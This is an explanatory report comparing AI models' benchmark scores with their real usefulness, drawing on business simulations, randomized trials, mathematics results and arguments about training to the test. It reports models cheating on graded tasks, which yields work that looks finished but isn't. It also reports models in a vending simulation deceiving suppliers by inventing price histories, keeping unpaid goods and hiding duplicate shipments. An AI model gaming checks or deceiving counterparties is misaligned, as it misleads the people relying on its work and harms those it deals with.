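The ranking by cheating rate partly follows general capability. The two leaders on Epoch's index cheated rarely, and Opus 5.5 cheated less than the older Opus 5. But the developer seems to matter at least as much. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The four open-weight models cheated at rates from 16.6% to 44.1%, less than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, even though open-weight models had struggled more than the leading closed ones with Epoch's office tasks.

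Small differences in the table mean little. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may not really cheat more often than GPT-6.2 Sol. The gap between either model and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance.

Other studies don't show a consistent link with capability either. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that more capable models were no more likely to attempt to cheat on AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI thinks the details of a model's training strongly influence whether it cheats. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) found mixed evidence. In one study, more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Another found the same pattern except for Claude, and a third found that more capable models cheated less.

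Cheating can widen the gap between scores and usefulness by both raising a model's score and making its work less useful. Suppose two models each pass 80 out of 100 automatically graded tasks, but one of them cheated on 20 of the 80. They have the same score, yet a company that used the cheating model for these tasks would get 20 pieces of work that looked finished but weren't. Since the company wouldn't know which 20, someone would have to check all 80.

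### Running a business

Running a business combines all these difficulties and goes on for much longer than most tests. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, created a simulation called Vending-Bench 2. The agent starts with $500 and one vending machine, and tries to earn as much as possible over a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent must set prices, manage stock and negotiate with suppliers, some of whom try to take advantage of it. Deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds.

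Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and its September post *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) give these average balances at the end of the year, to the nearest $100:

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's balance. It calculated this figure for a good player, so an ordinary shopkeeper might do much worse.

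General scores predict this ranking poorly. Opus 5.5 shared the top of Epoch's index with GPT-6 Astra in October but made 40% less money, and it also made less than the older Opus 5. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same score of 61 on its Intelligence Index, although Astra ended the year with 61% more money. Lee reports that Epoch's index puts Astra ahead of Sol, but only by 166 to 162. Each balance is an average of only five or six runs that varied a good deal, so the difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may be luck, but GPT-6 Astra's lead over both is harder to explain that way.

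A high balance doesn't always mean good management. Andon Labs found that all three models it tested in September deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. The deception made money in the simulation, but a real company that did the same might lose its suppliers or end up in court.

In a later Andon Labs test, reported in Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real companies on November 30, with $1,000 per company and no human help. The models had bank accounts, websites and email, and could pay for advertising. All 15 companies lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra's companies lost the least, an average of $89, but made no sales.

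Some of the other businesses did find customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a business called Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177, and one called Same Day Funeral Programs made two and lost $503. Ranking by profit over such a short period favored caution, since an agent that spent nothing would have beaten every model. Most human founders would also lose money in their first three days. The trial shows that the models couldn't make a quick profit, but not how they would do over a year or how they compare with people.

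Andon Labs also has AI running a café in Sweden and a shop with human employees and a three-year lease. Its interview with the podcast Latent Space covers the trouble that rotten tomatoes and other perishable goods cause such a business. A single café is a realistic test of a model but not a controlled one, because its takings also depend on the location, the weather and the staff.

### Whether better models will close the gap

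A defender of the scalar theory can reply that all these problems shrink as models improve, and the code reviews partly support this. According to METR, maintainers approved barely more of Claude Opus 4's solutions than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's failures were due only to poor code quality rather than to failing the automatic tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality.

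But problems that shrink at the same time may have different causes. Developers can work on code quality, honesty and long tasks separately, just as they may have worked on separate benchmarks. METR suggests that training may have created some of the gap, because developers often reward models for passing automatic checks, which does little to improve skills that no program can grade. If AI judges became good enough to grade documentation or design, developers could train models on those skills too.

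We can tell the causes apart by seeing what fixes the failure. Suppose maintainers reject a model's code because it ignores their naming rules. If the model writes acceptable code once shown the rules, it lacked information, and a higher general score would have helped little. A brilliant engineer has the same trouble in the first week of a new job. But guessing that such rules exist and looking for them takes ability, so a more capable model should need less help.

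Accumulated errors are easier to treat as low general ability. A model that makes fewer errors and detects more of those it makes should do better at long tasks of almost any kind, and an index with enough long tasks would reflect this. The vending-machine results suggest that current indexes miss part of what a year-long task requires. That is a fault in the choice of tests, and the scalar theory could still hold if adding such tasks left the overall ranking of models much the same.

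Cheating fits the theory least well, because it depends on how a model uses its abilities. A model could get better at programming, planning and negotiation yet cheat just as often, in ways that are harder to detect. Cheating that testers miss also raises the score employers use to choose a model.

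## What happens when people work with the models

In most of the tests so far, a model worked alone. At work, most people who use AI still give it only part of a task, so the benefit depends on the person as well as the model. The best evidence comes from randomized controlled trials, in which researchers randomly choose who may use AI and then compare the two groups' results. Random selection makes the groups alike, on average, in every other way, so a large enough difference in their results is probably due to the AI.

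### Medical advice for the public

Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmark papers, ran a trial of chatbots as medical advisers. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that nearly 1,300 people took part online. They read scenarios that doctors had written, such as a young man getting a severe headache after a night out. They then had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a family doctor or going to the hospital. Some used a chatbot, while the control group used other sources, mostly search engines.

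The chatbots were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that when the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models identified the condition 95% of the time and the right action about 56% of the time. People using the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and the right action about 44% of the time. People using search engines identified the condition more than 40% of the time, which was statistically significantly better than the chatbot users. The chatbot users' decisions about what to do were no better than the control group's.

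The models had the medical knowledge, but much of it did not get through to users. Testers often use simulated patients, who supply the relevant facts. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* reports that real people often left out some of these facts, and sometimes misunderstood or ignored the advice. The models also mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and users had trouble telling which were which.

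Small differences in wording could change the model's advice substantially. Two volunteers described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o, including a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One said they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised getting help at once. The other reported a "terrible headache", and the model suggested that it might be a migraine and recommended resting in a dark room. Following that advice could have been fatal. A doctor would probably have asked how suddenly the headache began.

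More medical knowledge might have helped very little, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose users pass on the important facts 60% of the time, the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and users accept its answer 60% of the time. The exchange then succeeds 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 34% of the time. A model that always named the right condition when given those facts would raise this to only 36%, but one that got the facts 90% of the time by asking better questions would raise it to 51%.

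A medical exam tests only the middle step, so a high score is weak evidence that a chatbot will help a patient. A defender of the scalar theory could reply that asking good questions is also a sign of intelligence, so more capable models should be better at it. The trial can't settle this. It also used invented cases, and people with real symptoms may describe them better or worse than the volunteers did.

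### Novices in a biology laboratory

Language models beat experts on some written biology tests, which has led to fears that they could help beginners make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the models help beginners in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks modeled on the steps of producing a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 of them, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

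Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance, but so few people succeeded that the trial might have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

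Other results were more favorable to the models. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore be anything from a moderate hindrance to a considerable help.

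The beginners had trouble getting accurate help with one task, joining pieces of DNA. People with AI requested their first materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents that an expert might have noticed. Using the models more didn't seem to help with growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching. Over the weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had.

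### Experienced programmers

Experts are better able than beginners to judge a model's answers, but they may not need its help. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real jobs, which took about two hours each on average, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues measured

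change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The result was +19%, so a job that would have taken an hour took about 71 minutes. Hardly anyone had expected this:

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| AI researchers' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
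| Measured result | +19% |

Even after finishing, the programmers believed that AI had cut an hour's job to 48 minutes.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They stress that many of these are specific to the setting, where people who knew the code very well worked on large projects with high standards. METR, where Becker and Rush work, bases its time horizons on newcomers to a project. A model that can match a newcomer may be little help to an insider, who is much faster.

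Earlier studies had found that AI made programmers more productive. In one trial, AI gave programmers a 56% speed-up on building a very basic web server, a task that probably resembles much of the model's training data. Studies in real workplaces found gains of 14% to 51%, but they used measures of output such as lines of code, which AI can increase by writing longer code that does nothing more.

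### Why the follow-up is hard to interpret

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) published the results:

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, original programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

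Both of the newer estimates suggest that AI saves time, but neither is clearly different from zero. METR calls them unreliable and thinks the real saving was probably larger. More programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people too. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some jobs because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

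Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25 hours out of 100. If the programmer leaves out four of the five jobs that AI speeds up, the researchers will see a saving of 5 hours out of 60, or about 8%. Tossing a coin to decide which jobs are done with AI makes the comparison fair for the jobs in the trial, but it can't correct for the ones left out.

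The first trial may have had some of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The size of the bias in the later trial is uncertain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to push the estimate up.

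Some programmers worked on other tasks while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI or choose the jobs. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours to make the same AI training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, which METR assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is some evidence for the usefulness claim, since Fable 5 had also done much better than Opus 4.6 on the Remote Labor Index. But it is one pilot with one task, and it compares only the two models, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

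### Trials that found gains

The largest success comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares this with AI-supported screening. The trial randomized 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, a program assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

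In a mammography trial reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women who didn't have cancer. Earlier results from the trial, summarized in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

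The trial's main purpose was to check that AI didn't lead to more interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. HealthDay (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that may be due to chance. Together with the detection rates, these figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. So for every 1,000 women, screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers, but the AI group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have done any harm.

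The conditions for using AI were much better here than in the Oxford trial. The program received the whole scan every time, so nobody had to choose what information to give it, and trained radiologists could judge its findings. The program was also specialized for reading images, so its success is weak evidence about how useful a general language model would be.

Language models have helped people with some medical training, though. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases of diseases that mostly affect the joints and immune system. Students with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. The students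 also avoided much of the problem that patients had in the Oxford trial, because someone had already picked out the important facts for the written cases.

AI may therefore help most when people know enough to use its answers but not enough to do the job easily themselves. This would fit the results for the medical students, the beginners in the laboratory and the expert programmers, but the trials differed in so many other ways that it is only a guess.

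### What people report about their own gains

Surveys usually give a more favorable picture than trials. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. The study's researchers work mainly for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. Hall adds in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the 637 scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saving on checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments, where the saved time may help less.

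Such reports are weak mainly because people have to compare what happened with what would have happened without AI, which they never see. In METR's first trial, the programmers' estimate was off by about 40 percentage points. The scientists' gain of seven hours is about a sixth of a 40-hour week, so an error that large would wipe it out, although nobody has shown that scientists misjudge their time as badly.

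People may also count work they wouldn't otherwise have done. In May, METR (2026) reported on a survey of 349 technical workers, who typically said AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of three days, but would never have spent three days on it without AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people reported that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable on two or more of the survey's measures. METR was able to look at the work of two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating.

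Expectations are even weaker evidence. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study for OpenAI, reports that 98% of the scientists who answered its survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

Companies can check records of finished work instead of relying on memory, but the records have to cover the whole team. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 programmers. Individuals were getting more done, but code review time and bugs per programmer had grown several times faster than their output. A programmer could honestly report saving an hour that a colleague then spent checking the code.

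### How far the results apply to newer models

Newer models have replaced all the language models in these trials, including Fable 5 from METR's November pilot, so the effect sizes shouldn't be applied to current models. The 19% slowdown came from programmers using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and by February 2026 METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier. The biology result may be out of date too, since newer models might give fewer incorrect DNA sequences.

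Trials will probably always lag behind the models. The Oxford trial appeared more than a year after its chatbots were released, and the Swedish trial published its main result almost five years after enrolling its first patients. But each new model still needs a trial that compares people working with and without it, because a model's score when working alone can't show whether people do better with it. The Oxford chatbots scored 95% on their own, but people who used them did no better than people who used a search engine.

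## Why test gains carried over to real results in some fields and not others

In medical advice and office work, models were less useful than their high test scores had led people to expect. In mathematics, though, models with higher scores also solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

### From a hard test to open problems

Professors and postdoctoral researchers spent weeks turning their own research into problems a computer can mark for Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark. The best model scored about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% by September 2026 and had solved the only problem no model had solved before.

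Some of the rise in scores may come from better marking. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a revision in June corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed 7. If the answer key was originally wrong for all 19, a perfect model would have scored only 62% before the revision.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the original problems, but this doesn't seem to have helped its models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference may be due to chance.

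Another worry is that models find answers without doing the mathematics. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Jay Pantone, who wrote several of the problems, said earlier models had solved two of them with numerical shortcuts. Astra's solution to the last unsolved problem, also one of Pantone's, was close to his own.

Over the same period, AI solved problems that had no answer key. In December 2026 Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which concerns rules for moving the points of an infinite-dimensional space. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every rule of a certain well-behaved kind must keep some smaller flat part of the space within itself, as a spinning globe keeps every point of its axis on the axis. A Claude model proved that the answer is no by constructing a rule that keeps no such part. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed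 counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes rebuilding the formal proof and running it through three proof checkers, which all accepted it.

Ordinary mathematicians use AI too. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using it in August 2026, up from 4% in April. In 6%, the authors credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

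### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 give four pairs, because the diagonals are too long. Pushing the square over into a diamond made of two equilateral triangles gives five. A large square grid with a spacing of 1 gives about 2*n* pairs.

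Erdős saw that a finer grid gives more pairs. Suppose five grid steps make one unit. A point well inside the grid then has four partners five steps away along the axes, and eight more that are three steps away along one axis and four along the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². That makes 12 partners instead of 4, so a very large grid has about 6*n* pairs. Still finer grids allow more.

The number of pairs equals *n* raised to some power. For Erdős's grids, this power is slightly above 1 but falls toward 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that every other arrangement would have the same limit, and for almost 80 years most experts agreed.

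In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had proved them wrong. The model used more complicated number systems than the one behind the square grid, which produce many more pairs one unit apart. In its arrangements, the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount no matter how large *n* gets. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that the power can be 1.014.

Disproving the unit distance conjecture was very different from answering a test question. The model had to look for a counterexample and then supply a full proof. Few people believed a counterexample existed, so anyone who had written an answer key in April would probably have marked the model wrong. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians, gives a simplified version of the proof and comments on it. One of the nine, Timothy Gowers, writes that he would have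 recommended the model's paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation" if a person had written it.

### How often the models succeed

Companies announce their successes and seldom their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, therefore fixed a list of 68 open problems in advance and gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300. A model had to submit a proof that a computer could check. The table compares three of the models' results with their Tier 4 scores:

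| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Open Erdős problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 0 of 68 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | 0 of 68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 2 of 68 |

The model with the highest test score was the only one to solve any of the open problems, as the scalar theory would predict. But the scores were a poor guide to how much research the models could do, since one that had solved 90% of Tier 4 solved none of the open problems. In some failures, the model may have found a proof but been unable to formalize it. More attempts and larger budgets raised Astra's total to five solved problems, at a cost of over $220,000.

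The count rose quickly after that, and by October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a single OpenAI release that month. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and released results on 372. OpenAI counted 63% of those as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems posed. A complete computer-checked proof accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

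A 6% success rate is excellent in research mathematics, where failed attempts do little harm, though it would be terrible for an employee. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each of the 372 results cost about 11 times that, including failures. This is still cheap for solving a problem that specialists could not, provided someone can tell the good proofs from the bad ones.

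### Software security and forecasting

Security researchers have a similar advantage, because an attack on a program either works or doesn't. OpenAI was concerned that GPT-6 Astra might have been trained on some of the old software flaws in ExploitBench, so it built a second test from flaws of the previous three months. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on the original test and 39% on the second. The original score was therefore a poor guide to Astra's performance on new flaws, but during the second test Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

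The effect is visible outside the tests. By mid-November, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

Fixing the flaws is much slower. VulnCheck also reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws that its AI had found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that 217 were marked as fixed and that Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had a fix. Running an attack shows that a flaw is real, but a maintainer has to judge whether a repair will break something else and whether it belongs in the project.

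AI systems have also done well at forecasting, although forecasts, unlike mathematical results, can't be proved in advance. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reports that in a separate comparison, ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in the spring of 2025. Every forecasting question eventually gets a clear answer, and developers can practice on thousands of old questions, as long as the model hasn't already read what happened.

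### Training for the test

These successes came on tasks that a model can practice many times and whose results someone can easily check. A business plan is harder to check, because a bad one may look fine for a year.

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was confusing to see models do so well on tests while having so little economic impact. He compared them to a student who spends 10,000 hours preparing for programming contests and memorizes every technique. Another student who practices for 100 hours and also does well will probably have the better career. The Yale Review quotes Sutskever as saying, "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people."

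Companies now do much of this training in purpose-built environments. Each contains a task, the tools for doing it, and a program that grades the result. The grades serve as the rewards in reinforcement learning. Sutskever suspects that companies choose these tasks partly to do well on particular benchmarks.

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a month of work can either improve a model's general programming ability, which adds two points to its test score, or teach it the quirks of that test, which adds five. A team that wants the highest score will choose the second. Even without cheating, its score will then rise faster than its model's usefulness.

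The website tokenfeed describes an experiment at Anthropic in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to have a weak AI model teach a stronger one. Within five days they had scored almost perfectly on Anthropic's measure and beaten a team of human researchers. Anthropic then tried the winning method on a production model and found no statistically significant improvement. One failure doesn't make the method worthless, but the near-perfect score was clearly a poor predictor of how it would do in production.

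### Reed's argument that most work can't be practiced

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that once AI can do AI research, it still won't quickly become superhuman at everything else, because systems also need something to practice on. Many people in the industry expect that it will.

Reed's first premise is that getting good at most things takes practice. Models seem to be good at what they have had a chance to practice, which would explain how one could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be far from able to work as a lawyer. Reed cites the company Mechanize, which says that one engineer spends a week building each of its training environments to fix a single failure noticed in a leading model. Reed suggests that this piecemeal work would hardly be necessary if training in one environment improved many other skills.

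The next premise is that AI companies don't have the data for most kinds of practice. The internet is full of writing about work but has few records of people doing it. Programming is the main exception, since the code people post online is the work itself. For most other jobs, Reed compares the training to teaching a chess program with commentary on games instead of the games themselves. A founder's memoir might describe raising money from investors, but it won't include the hundreds of small decisions made during the negotiations.

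Reed argues that even a model that learned a thousand times more from each example wouldn't get around this, because for most tasks the relevant data don't exist at all. This is an exaggeration for many jobs, because companies have years of emails, drafts and accounts. But those records are private, and Reed concludes that their owners have more bargaining power than they realize.

Simulation is the other obvious way around the shortage, but Reed gives two reasons why it would fail. First, somebody has to grade the simulated work reliably. Project maintainers would reject about half of the code that passes automatic tests, and grading would be even less reliable for a task that nobody in the company understands. Second, Reed draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that what people want becomes known only through what they do in a real market. A simulated restaurant has only the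 customers its designers imagine, so a model that practiced there might learn to satisfy preferences that real customers don't have.

Reed concludes that models will become very good at most work only by doing it in the real economy, or in factories and offices that AI companies build for the purpose. Both are slow and expensive. A system that improved itself in isolation would keep getting better at its own tests, which is the "Goodhart singularity" of the title.

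AI systems now predict elections and other human decisions about as well as professionals do, and they learned to do this largely from records of the past. This counts against Reed's premise about simulation, that a model cut off from the market can't work out what people will do. Running a restaurant is still harder than predicting a customer, because the owner's choices change what the customers do next.

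People also learn new jobs as they go, without thousands of practice runs, and a machine might do the same. Reed doubts that a company could develop this ability without a wide range of real problems to test it on. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides some evidence against Reed's view, reporting that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels in the test's unfamiliar games. But a game is much smaller than a job, and Astra's 99.9% score depended on software that preserved its earlier reasoning. It scored 62.7% when it had to rely on notes it chose to keep.

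### Whether a new theorem counts as practice

The results in mathematics look like evidence of generalization, because a model can't practice a proof that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI says the unit distance result came from a general-purpose model with no special training for mathematics or for that problem. Such a model may still have practiced a lot of mathematics as part of its general training.

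The mathematicians who studied the proof found that many of its ideas were already in print. According to Thomas Bloom, a person would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, think other number systems were worth exploring, and know the relevant number theory well enough to finish. Few people met all these conditions. Bloom credits AI's surprising results to great patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. These are roughly the strengths one would expect of Sutskever's first student.

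Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the hints could begin with "look for a counterexample" and then "take the best known construction and generalize it". Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short. He was relieved that the model had found a counterexample, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed a major new idea.

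That reassurance has weakened since May. Only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release were counterexamples, so the models can do more than search for counterexamples. It is harder to say how many of the other proofs contain new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged existing work.

A test in October separated the parts of a mathematician's job that a computer can check from the parts it can't. First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems with short known solutions, and thirty experts graded the anonymous answers. GPT-6 Astra alone solved 7 of the 10 for $36, while ProofCouncil, a system that calls Astra many times, solved 9 for $1,888. Yet only 4 of Astra's 10 solutions cited earlier work adequately, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers got negative average scores for their writing. One reason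 may be that no program can reliably grade whether an explanation is clear. This may matter more than a lack of examples, which can't be the whole reason because the models had read an enormous amount of mathematical writing.

The models generalize from problems they have practiced to new problems in the same field. But proving a new theorem is only weak evidence that practice in mathematics makes a model better at managing a project. Claude's lead in software, for example, didn't make it exceptional at mathematics.

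### The reply from earlier language models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the main reply in an interview with Patel. He compared reinforcement learning to the training of early language models such as GPT-2, which gained a range of skills just from learning to predict web text. On this view, a model trained in a single environment learns a narrow skill, but one trained in a wide enough variety of environments will gain abilities that none of them covered.

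Reed finds the comparison weak. By May 2026, companies had been using reinforcement learning heavily for more than a year, and Reed thinks they would have shown off this kind of generalization if they had found it. That suspicion is reasonable, but narrow training is weak evidence that companies don't expect broad generalization. A company that did expect it might still build a programming environment, because programmers pay well for a model that programs well now.

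### What each view predicts for work without cheap checks

Reed's view implies that progress in management, teaching and negotiation will come one field at a time, after companies have used models in each field and recorded what worked. Scores on tests of such work could rise much earlier. If Amodei is right, new models should get better at these jobs at about the same time as they improve at programming, even where nobody has built a training environment.

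METR found that models improved about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones, which slightly favors Amodei's view. But a program could still grade all of METR's tasks, so they weren't the kind of work Reed has in mind. A better test would track models' progress in a trade that no company had trained them for, but outsiders rarely know which trades those are.

Mathematics may provide its own test, because part of a mathematician's job is deciding what to ask. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often harder than answering it, and a proof checker can't grade a question. Reed's view implies that AI will keep solving other people's problems for a long time before it poses good ones, but Gowers guesses that it will soon be good at asking interesting questions and building theories too.

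## How capability turns into economic value

Anthropic's solution to the invariant subspace problem added almost nothing to world economic output. A capable model produces economic gains only after someone builds a product around it, people learn to use the product, and firms change how they work. If most of the gap between AI's test scores and its economic effects arises in those later steps, even an accurate score could be a poor predictor of next year's profits.

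### When a firm's tasks differ from the benchmark's

A benchmark averages a model's results over one mix of tasks, while each firm has its own mix. The economist Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, models what happens when the two differ. Call the average cost of a model's mistakes its loss. Since both losses are weighted averages, the difference between them is

firm's loss − benchmark's loss = Σ (firm's share − benchmark's share) × loss on the task

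added up over all tasks. Suppose there are only two:

| | Loss | Share of benchmark | Share of firm's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task X | 2% | 90% | 40% |
| Task Y | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Average loss | | 4.8% | 18.8% |

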